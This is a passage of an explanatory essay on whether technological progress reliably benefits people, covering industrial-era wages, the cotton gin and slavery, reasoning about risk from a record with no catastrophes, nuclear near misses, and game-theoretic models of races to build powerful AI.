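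Some people who moved to towns may have thought the higher wages were worth the risk to their health, but their children had no choice. Much of the danger came from filthy water and crowded housing, which no single employer or tenant could fix. These conditions were an externality of industrial growth, and the remedy was mostly sewers and clean water.

Heights also suggest that childhoods got worse. In 1990 Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory concluded from military recruits' records that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. John Komlos dates the start of the decline to the 18th century. Both findings may be distorted because the British army relied on volunteers, a problem that Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz raised in 2017. When civilian jobs paid well, taller and healthier men had less reason to enlist, so recruits could get shorter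 even if the population did not. Town death rates are better evidence because they include everyone who died.

Handloom weavers clearly ended up worse off. Spinning machines first made yarn cheap and weavers scarce, and a weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, but it was back to 75 by 1830. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The power loom ended the trade, but pay had been falling since 1805 while people were still joining, so competition among the weavers themselves must have caused some of the decline. Threshing machines also took away farm labourers' winter work, and many of them rioted in the early 1830s.

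### The cotton gin

The British mills needed raw cotton, and American planters had trouble supplying it because the seeds stuck to the fibre. One person could clean about a pound a day by hand, according to Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*. In 1793 Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, which combed the seeds out. PBS's *Growth and Entrenchment of Slavery* quotes his boast that two people with a gin could clean as much cotton as a hundred people without one.

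The cotton gin made slavery more profitable, even though it did the work of 98 out of every 100 people cleaning cotton. Cleaning had been the bottleneck, and without it a planter could sell as much cotton as his enslaved workers could grow and pick. There was no machine for picking. The first two census figures below come from PBS and the later ones from Macmillan's *Cotton Kingdom, Slave Empire*. The cotton figures come from Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830* and, for 1860, UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)*.

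| Year | Enslaved people in the United States | Bales of cotton |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,897 | 3,135 |
| 1810 | 1.2 million | 177,638 |
| 1830 | about 2 million | 731,452 |
| 1860 | almost 4 million | 3,841,000 |

The census totals do not prove that cotton caused the increase, since the free population grew even faster, partly through immigration. Prices are stronger evidence. UNCG Libraries reports that the average price of an enslaved person rose from $600 to $1,800. Because the price tripled even as the number of enslaved people grew more than fivefold, demand must have risen greatly. The historian Curtis Nettels writes that rice and indigo did not employ additional enslaved workers after 1800, which leaves cotton as the main cause of slavery's expansion.

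The gin was not the only cause. FSCJ's *The Creation Of The Cotton Kingdom* also mentions a fast-growing variety of cotton, steam power and the land that the government took from Native Americans. But that cotton and land would have been worth much less to planters without a cheap way to clean the crop.

Many people gained from the cotton gin, including poor families on both sides of the Atlantic who could now afford cotton clothes. But it badly harmed the enslaved people who grew the cotton. Slaveholders and traders moved more than a million of them from the Atlantic coast to the new plantations, often away from their families. Enslaved people were a minority nationally, though by 1860 they were more than half the population of Mississippi and South Carolina. Average income could easily have risen despite this harm, making the change look like progress.

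### When do workers share in the gains?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use cases like these to argue against the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself. Loungani's *Live Long and Prosper* (2023) quotes their claim that early industrial machines "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years", which is at the long end of the estimates. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain only if the technology makes employers want more labour and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the proceeds.

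The first condition depends on what one more worker adds. Suppose 20 people in a workshop each make 10 lamps a day. The owner buys a machine that lets 2 people make 240 lamps a day. Output per worker rises from 10 to 120, but a third worker would add nothing, and 18 people lose their jobs. Suppose instead that the owner buys better tools, and all 20 people make 12 lamps each. The workshop still produces 240 lamps, but an extra worker now adds 12 lamps rather than 10, so the owner and his rivals have a reason to hire more people and to offer them higher wages. Handloom weavers were in the second situation when machine-spun yarn arrived, and in the first when the power loom followed.

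The cotton gin shows why the first condition is not enough. It greatly raised the demand for field labour, but the enslaved labourers gained nothing because they could not refuse the work or leave for a better offer. The extra value of their work raised the price that one owner paid another for them. In Britain, by contrast, workers could organise. According to Loungani, Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later rise in British wages both to new industries that needed people, such as railways, and to workers who demanded better pay and conditions.

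Several economists are unconvinced. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, objects that later versions of the same textile machines spread through China and Bangladesh while incomes there rose fast. Incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. A defender could reply that these factories sold to the whole world and hired people from poor farms, so they needed more workers despite the machines. That is plausible, but it means that a loom's effect depends at least as much on the surrounding market as on the technology.

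Smith also thinks the argument is circular. Electric appliances and the telegraph replaced plenty of labour, and Acemoglu and Johnson seem to count them as good for workers mainly because wages rose at the time. This matters because their main proposal is to steer inventors towards technology that complements workers, which would require officials to know an invention's effects before it exists. Smith recalls that leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists went up. He also found no case in the book of a union or government persuading a company to develop a more worker-friendly technology. He would rather let companies invent what they like and then raise workers' share through wage subsidies and collective bargaining.

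Other critics attack the book's treatment of power. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, including through persuasion. Smith complains that this definition makes power the explanation for every outcome, and a reviewer for the libertarian Cato Institute that it blurs the difference between a government's command and a voluntary choice. CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank, objects that the book neglects how much the people at the top rely on political power to secure their own gains. It agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson that English landlords enclosed common fields to gain control of land, noting that many villages had adopted better crop rotations without enclosure.

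The part of the theory about bargaining power holds up best against these objections. Critics who object to the broad definition can still accept that slavery was coercion and that it determined who gained from the cotton gin. The part about demand for labour is logically sound but hard to use for forecasting. It also isn't needed to explain Engels' pause, since slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population could account for most of it.

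### How long did people wait?

Later generations did gain, and poverty and child mortality are now far lower than in 1800, but how long people waited varied a great deal. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describe impaired growth followed by 6,000 years, or about 240 generations, of gradual recovery. In Britain, real wages did not start rising quickly until around 1840, some sixty years after the pause began, by which time a weaver who was 30 in 1805 would have been 65.

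Slavery in the United States lasted another 72 years after Whitney invented the cotton gin, ending in 1865. Many freed people then stayed in the cotton fields as sharecroppers, renting land in exchange for part of the crop. *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* (Abbott, 2018) describes how landowners often cheated them and used violence to keep them working off debts that never ended. Machines had largely replaced hand picking by the 1950s, more than 150 years after the gin made it so profitable.

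The later gains came too late for many of the weavers, so the claim that technological progress reliably benefits people was false for them. Someone who cares only about the total benefit across all generations may still think the wait was worthwhile, especially in Britain.

It also matters whether the wait was necessary. Allen believes it largely was in Britain, where he writes that wages rising in line with productivity "was not a viable option" because the profits had to pay for the new machines and towns. Yet he estimates that capitalists saved only about 20 percent of their income and landowners about 14 percent. In principle, a tax on the income they spent could have paid for many houses and sewers without taking anything from wages. But Parliament represented the people who would have paid such a tax, and most working men could not vote until 1867. The cotton gin is an easier case,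 because the machine would have cleaned cotton just as well for free workers, so slavery was not necessary for cheap cloth.

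## Does a good record make the next technology safe?

Farming, factories and the cotton gin harmed many people, but others survived to enjoy the later gains. A technology that destroyed civilisation would leave nobody to benefit later. No invention has done this so far, which is good evidence for the average claim, but the reliability claim also covers future inventions.

Surgeons face a similar problem after performing a new operation 100 times without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that if something has not happened in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For 100 operations, that is 3 percent. If the risk of death were 3 percent, 100 operations in a row without a death would happen only about one time in twenty, and if the risk were higher,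 even less often.

Suppose that people have made 100 major inventions without a civilisation-ending disaster, and that every invention carries the same independent risk of causing one. The table shows how well different levels of risk fit that record and what each would mean for the next 50 inventions.

| Risk per invention | Chance of 100 without a disaster | Chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 |
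|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 78% |
| 1% | 37% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |

The 78 percent figure assumes the highest risk that the record leaves open, so it is not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. A forecast also needs a view of how plausible each level of risk was before the record began. If every risk from zero to 100 percent was equally plausible, the chance of a disaster in the next 50 inventions is 33 percent. Another standard neutral starting point gives 18 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such starting points can conflict, and recommends using all the available information instead. For example, what we already know about bicycles is enough to tell us that a new kind will not end civilisation, even without a long record.

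The assumption of equal risk fails because some inventions, such as bicycles, could never destroy civilisation. If only 5 of the 100 inventions could have done so, the relevant record is 5 successes, which is compatible with a risk of up to 45 percent for the next invention of that kind. The assumption of independence can also fail. People may learn from one dangerous technology how to handle another, which lowers the later risks. But if the same few institutions keep many technologies safe, the 100 successes are closer to one long test of those institutions, and if they collapsed, several technologies could become dangerous at once. Some of the tests are also unfinished, since nuclear weapons could still destroy civilisation.

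The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, after the shuttle program had completed 24 successful flights. On some of those flights, hot gas had unexpectedly eroded the seals in the booster rockets. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. In the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. By the rule for surgeons, 24 safe flights could rule out only a risk above about 12 percent per flight.

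### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

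Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In that case, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and other physicists would have found the method anyway. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces of it would still have been everywhere.

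Even if only one person in ten million wanted to blow up a city, a world of 8 billion people would contain 800 of them. Bostrom argues that physics happened to make nuclear bombs difficult to build, and that nobody in 1933 could have counted on this.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a condition in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident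 that it is false.

Even without putting bombs in everyone's hands, a black ball could give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or let billions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. It could also have a danger that its inventors overlook. Theory can replace a missing safety record only if the theory is right. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had expected to contribute nothing supplied much of the energy.

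The economist Robin Hanson objects, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. This is a good reply to people who say the world is already growing more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single discovery could change the situation abruptly, as nuclear fission did. Hanson also worries that reasoning from unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. This worry is serious because Bostrom argues that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. A government with that power could become a permanent tyranny, which might be as hard to undo as the disaster the surveillance was meant to prevent.

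The urn is also misleading in one respect, because it suggests that the colour of each ball is fixed. A new pathogen is much less dangerous if people can already develop vaccines quickly. Bostrom partly allows for this by saying that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. The order in which people make discoveries therefore matters, and they have some influence over it.

### Nuclear near misses

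No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, the chance of going 81 years without such use would be 44 percent, compared with 92 percent if the yearly risk were 0.1 percent. The clean record therefore does little to distinguish a fairly safe arrangement from one ten times as dangerous, though near misses might be better evidence.

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced at night to charge its batteries. It carried one nuclear torpedo, unknown to the American forces hunting it. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents, American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and automatic cannons firing. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew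 to ready the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The men who reported the order had not seen the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided the subject of nuclear use in his only public account. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) also mentions accounts in which the submarine never came close to launching. If the more alarming version is correct, a man standing in a stairway helped prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. The submarine commanders kept the incident quiet for decades, so to everyone else the day looked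 like a success for deterrence.

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 also came at a tense time. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made watching for Western preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective. By the time of the alarm, he was leading the country. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes how a satellite reported one missile launch from Montana and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missiles.

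The common description of Petrov as the man who saved the world is probably an exaggeration. Several levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces at the time planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. But according to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command that made the forces ready to receive a launch order. His decision removed that risk, and nobody knows how well the remaining safeguards would have worked that night.

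Experts draw opposite conclusions from such cases. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying instructions. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues, who contrast these two views, list 60 incidents but decline to estimate the probability of nuclear war, because they think any estimate would be mostly guesswork.

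The disagreement is hard to settle because both groups of experts can point to the same peaceful outcome. In a hypothetical calculation with 60 incidents, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was 55 percent if each incident had a 1 percent chance of leading to one, and 94 percent if each had a 0.1 percent chance. The list of incidents is also incomplete. Bennett points out in *Historical Case Study* that governments have strong reasons to hide close calls, so the known cases give only a lower bound on the total.

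### Do survivors see a biased record?

A surgeon whose patient dies is still there to record the death. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody could record it, so every record that anyone reads comes from a world that survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. (The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that no survivor could observe.)

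Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a gigantic volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and, if it happens, a 10 percent chance of leaving human survivors. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, so people who judged the risk by the frequency among surviving planets would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If eruptions always killed everyone, no survivor would find evidence of one, and they conclude that the historical record could then give no confidence at all.

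Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true risk. People who read a geological record instead know how many eruptions they have found and want to work out the risk. For them, life's long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low.

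Now suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 percent, and 1,000 calm ones, where it is 10 percent. Each eruption still has a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. After ten periods, people are alive on only 2 or 3 of the dangerous planets, but on about 390 of the calm ones. If someone finds exactly one eruption in those ten periods, the odds are about 39 to 1 that they are on a calm planet. The observed frequency of one in ten is therefore a good guide to the risk on that person's planet.

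The answer depends on whether people can treat their own survival as evidence of low risk when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance and could have seen it die. She would reasonably infer from Earth's long survival that the risk was low. People on Earth know the same history, so Thomas sees no reason for them to infer anything different. This argument is convincing, but it relies on a disputed view of how to reason about one's own place in the world. It also requires a long record and a steady risk, which a new technology does not have.

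The nuclear record is weak evidence of safety mainly because it is short and covers very different circumstances. The anthropic shadow weakens it only a little further. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes how people apply the survivor argument to the Cold War. They say that if any of several near misses had gone slightly differently, nobody would be here to ask, so peace is weak evidence that deterrence works. But even a full-scale nuclear war would probably have left many people alive. If the chance of leaving survivors is 90 percent instead of 10 percent, the 5.5 in the volcano example falls to less than 1.1.

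### Learning from mistakes

Optimists object to treating the future as a series of blind draws. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that Russian roulette is a bad model for civilisation, because its odds are fixed and anyone can calculate them. The fate of civilisation depends on knowledge people have not created yet, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Deutsch holds that problems are inevitable but soluble, and that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. He defines wealth as the range of physical changes people can bring about, so a richer society can do more about a plague, a drought or an approaching asteroid. In his view, holding technology back does not make people safe, because it leaves them exposed to dangers they could have learned to prevent.

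Caution would not have protected earlier civilisations from a large asteroid impact, for example, but in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it.

Steven Pinker adds evidence that people do learn to control dangerous technology. In *Enlightenment Now*, he reports that over the twentieth century Americans became 95 percent less likely to die at work and 99 percent less likely to die in a plane crash. He also doubts that lone attackers are becoming much more powerful, because advanced weapons usually require a team and a supply network, and every extra person may blunder, lose heart or talk to the police. The nuclear powers have learned some lessons too. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis, and Soviet engineers rewrote the faulty warning program after 1983.

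If people learn fast enough, the long-run risk can stay limited even though invention never stops. Suppose the next invention carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, and each one after that is 10 percent less risky than the one before. The chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 inventions is then 26 percent, and all later inventions together add almost nothing to it. If the risk instead stays at 3 percent per invention, the chance is 78 percent over the next 50, and disaster eventually becomes nearly certain.

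This is the strongest part of the optimists' case, because it gives a reason for the good record to continue. But aviation became safe because investigators could study the wreckage of thousands of crashes. People can't learn this way from an accident that kills everyone, and they learn too late from one that spreads faster than they can respond. Deutsch can rightly answer that people also learn by criticising theories before they act, as the physicists did in 1945, but the error of 1954 shows how such criticism can fail. His argument that nobody can calculate the odds also counts against confidence that they are good. Even soluble problems hurt people when the solution comes too late, or when a society has the knowledge to solve them but lacks the institutions to use it.

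### What delay costs

Delaying a useful technology also harms people. In 2024, 4.9 million young children died. If a new technology could prevent a tenth of such deaths, each year of delay would result in about 490,000 preventable deaths at that rate. Bostrom accepts the general point, and writes that stopping technological development completely would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell go further in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), presenting an economic model in which faster progress can make humanity safer overall. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at a dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, so they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive and become willing to give up more of it for safety. Under good policy, the model's yearly risk of existential catastrophe first rises with technology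 and then falls.

Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe is then 63 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 39 percent. But if having less time for testing doubles the yearly risk, the chance rises to 64 percent. And if the danger comes from each new invention, as in Bostrom's urn, moving through the same inventions faster does not reduce it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that acceleration can add risk directly, and that bad enough policy can reverse their result. Their model is therefore a good argument against assuming that slower is always safer, but we can't conclude from it that speeding up a particular technology would reduce the risk.

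In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger would be worth accepting. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction, and people can stop using it at any time. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption a year. That is less than the 10 percent people gain, so they keep using AI. As they grow richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

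How soon that happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra goods. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years. They would face about a one in three chance of extinction over that time, and would be 55 times as rich if they survived. If extra goods lose their value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of about 4 percent. Economists can't measure this preference precisely enough to choose between these recommendations. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would greatly extend their lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years rather than more goods. Someone who also counts all the generations that extinction would prevent should accept much less risk.

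Both models calculate the best policy for society as a whole. A company or state racing a rival keeps much of the gain from moving faster, while most of the added danger falls on everyone else. So it has reason to accept more risk than is best in either model, even if its leaders understand the danger.

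## How does competition lead to outcomes nobody wants?

Suppose two firms are racing to build the same powerful AI system, and each must choose to be careful or fast. The firm that finishes first gains 100, unless its system causes a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if the winner was careful and 25 percent if it was fast. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90 percent of the time. If there is a disaster, both firms lose 50, whichever one caused it.

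If both are careful, each firm wins half the time and collects the prize in 95 percent of its wins, which is worth 47.5 on average. The 5 percent chance of losing 50 takes away 2.5, leaving 45. If one firm switches to fast, it wins 90 percent of the time and avoids a disaster in three-quarters of those wins, which is worth 67.5. The chance of a disaster rises to 23 percent (not quite 25, because the careful firm sometimes wins), which takes away 11.5 and leaves the fast firm with 56. The careful firm gets −2, since it rarely wins but loses just as much in a disaster.

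| A firm's choice | Its payoff if a disaster costs 50 | Its payoff if a disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 45 | 37.5 |
| Fast, rival careful | 56 | 21.5 |
| Careful, rival fast | −2 | −36.5 |
| Fast, rival fast | 25 | −12.5 |

When a disaster costs 50, a firm does better by being fast whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast. Each gets 25 instead of the 45 it would get if both were careful, and a disaster is five times as likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the mill owners' neglect of their dam. A promise to be careful would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

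When a disaster costs each firm 200, the race is an assurance game, in which each firm does best to be careful if its rival is careful and fast if its rival is fast. A firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to be careful too. Two firms that would both much rather be careful can still end up racing, and losing 12.5 each, because neither trusts the other. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game once a disaster costs each firm more than about 111. A firm should be careful against a rival it knows to be fast only if a disaster costs more than 1,400.

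In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher applies similar reasoning to rival countries choosing whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. If losing control of superintelligence would be nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking a mutual pause isn't worthwhile when the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold, a treaty can hold without punishments as long as each side can check that the other is complying.

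The post quotes two people who think such a treaty would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that it would be too easy for one side to break out and gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, because a country that secretly builds a superintelligence it can control has already won by the time anyone could retaliate. The post responds that however bad losing is, it never turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the worse losing is, the more a country must trust its rival before it pauses. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and the result would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be at least 71 percent sure.

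The countries also have to agree about the danger. A country that puts the chance of losing control at 2 percent may see a prisoner's dilemma and cheat, while its rival sees an assurance game and keeps its word. And leaders may value winning more than the post assumes. One reader comments that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

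### Racing to the precipice

In practice, there are often more than two developers, and each can choose from many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams, n. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds the first AI. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

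A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The two firms in the example above have an enmity of 0.67 if the loss from a disaster is 50, and 0.33 if it is 200.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ points, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds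 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It rises with μ, because a team gains little from skipping precautions if the race depends mainly on ability. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Teams and enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
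|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on speed that it would lack if it did not know its rank. When everyone can see the ranking, a leader that is far ahead can take precautions, but one with a rival close behind cuts them until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

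More teams can sometimes make the race safer. If each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking (μ is 6 and enmity 0.5), the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also assumes that the race has a single winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. The result about information applies only to what teams know about one another's ability. Knowing about a rival's precautions could have the opposite effect, because firms in an assurance game are careful only if they can trust their rivals to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

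### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

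The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that they do this "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win.

The two-firm race works the same way when a disaster means a loss of 200. If both firms are fast, each expects to lose 12.5. A firm that drops out while its rival stays fast still has a 25 percent chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 50, so it is better off staying in. But if the rival slowed down once it had no competitor, the expected loss from dropping out would be 10. A firm should therefore drop out if it expects its rival to slow down, and stay in otherwise.

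Economists usually advise investors to wait when a project is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan tries to explain this as a preemption game, where each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals are usually the worst case and that further rivals reduce recklessness. This is nearly the opposite of what the Chicago model, which Polborn co-wrote a year later, concludes about the number of rivals. In the 2025 model, every developer's technology comes into use, and the least restrained one determines the danger to everyone. Loosening restrictions makes a developer more likely to win, but the gain shrinks as the number of developers grows. It is proportional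 to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which is 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

In Polborn's model, all the developers end up equally reckless, even if some care much more about winning than others. A developer that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on the least restrained developer. The developer most eager to win therefore sets the level of recklessness for all of them. So adding developers makes the race safer only if none of the newcomers is much more eager to win than those already in it.

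The models give different results because new firms affect the contest differently in each. In the Chicago model, new firms divide up a fixed pool of resources, while in Polborn's, each new firm makes every other firm's efforts less decisive. Nobody has enough evidence to say which is closer to the real AI industry, so advice to merge AI companies, or to encourage more of them, is poorly supported. In both models a single developer takes less risk than two would, but neither model measures the danger of giving one company or government that much power.

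In the Chicago model, more resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they also make it safer, because firms can put them into both safety and speed. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm also has a reason to commit publicly to a slower, safer approach, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too. In the two-firm race, this works if the cost of a disaster is set at 200, because a fast firm would do better by slowing down once it knows its rival will be careful. If the cost is only 50, the rival will take advantage of the firm's caution.

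The length of a race also affects its outcome. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, simulates developers who can follow or ignore safety rules. When someone can win quickly, developers who ignore the rules win and society is worse off. When winning takes much longer, developers' interests conflict with society's only under some conditions, and in some cases society would benefit if developers took more risks. In a later article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races likely to end soonest need regulation most, and that a single rule for all races would work badly.

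### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that people respond sensibly to payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how pairs of volunteers behaved in a race. In each round, a player chose a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who always chose the unsafe move faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

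The researchers had predicted that players would choose the unsafe move less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor. In the main analyses, which cover 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

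This gives some support to the view that people race because others are racing. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody. Every player also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

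### What could reward a careful firm?

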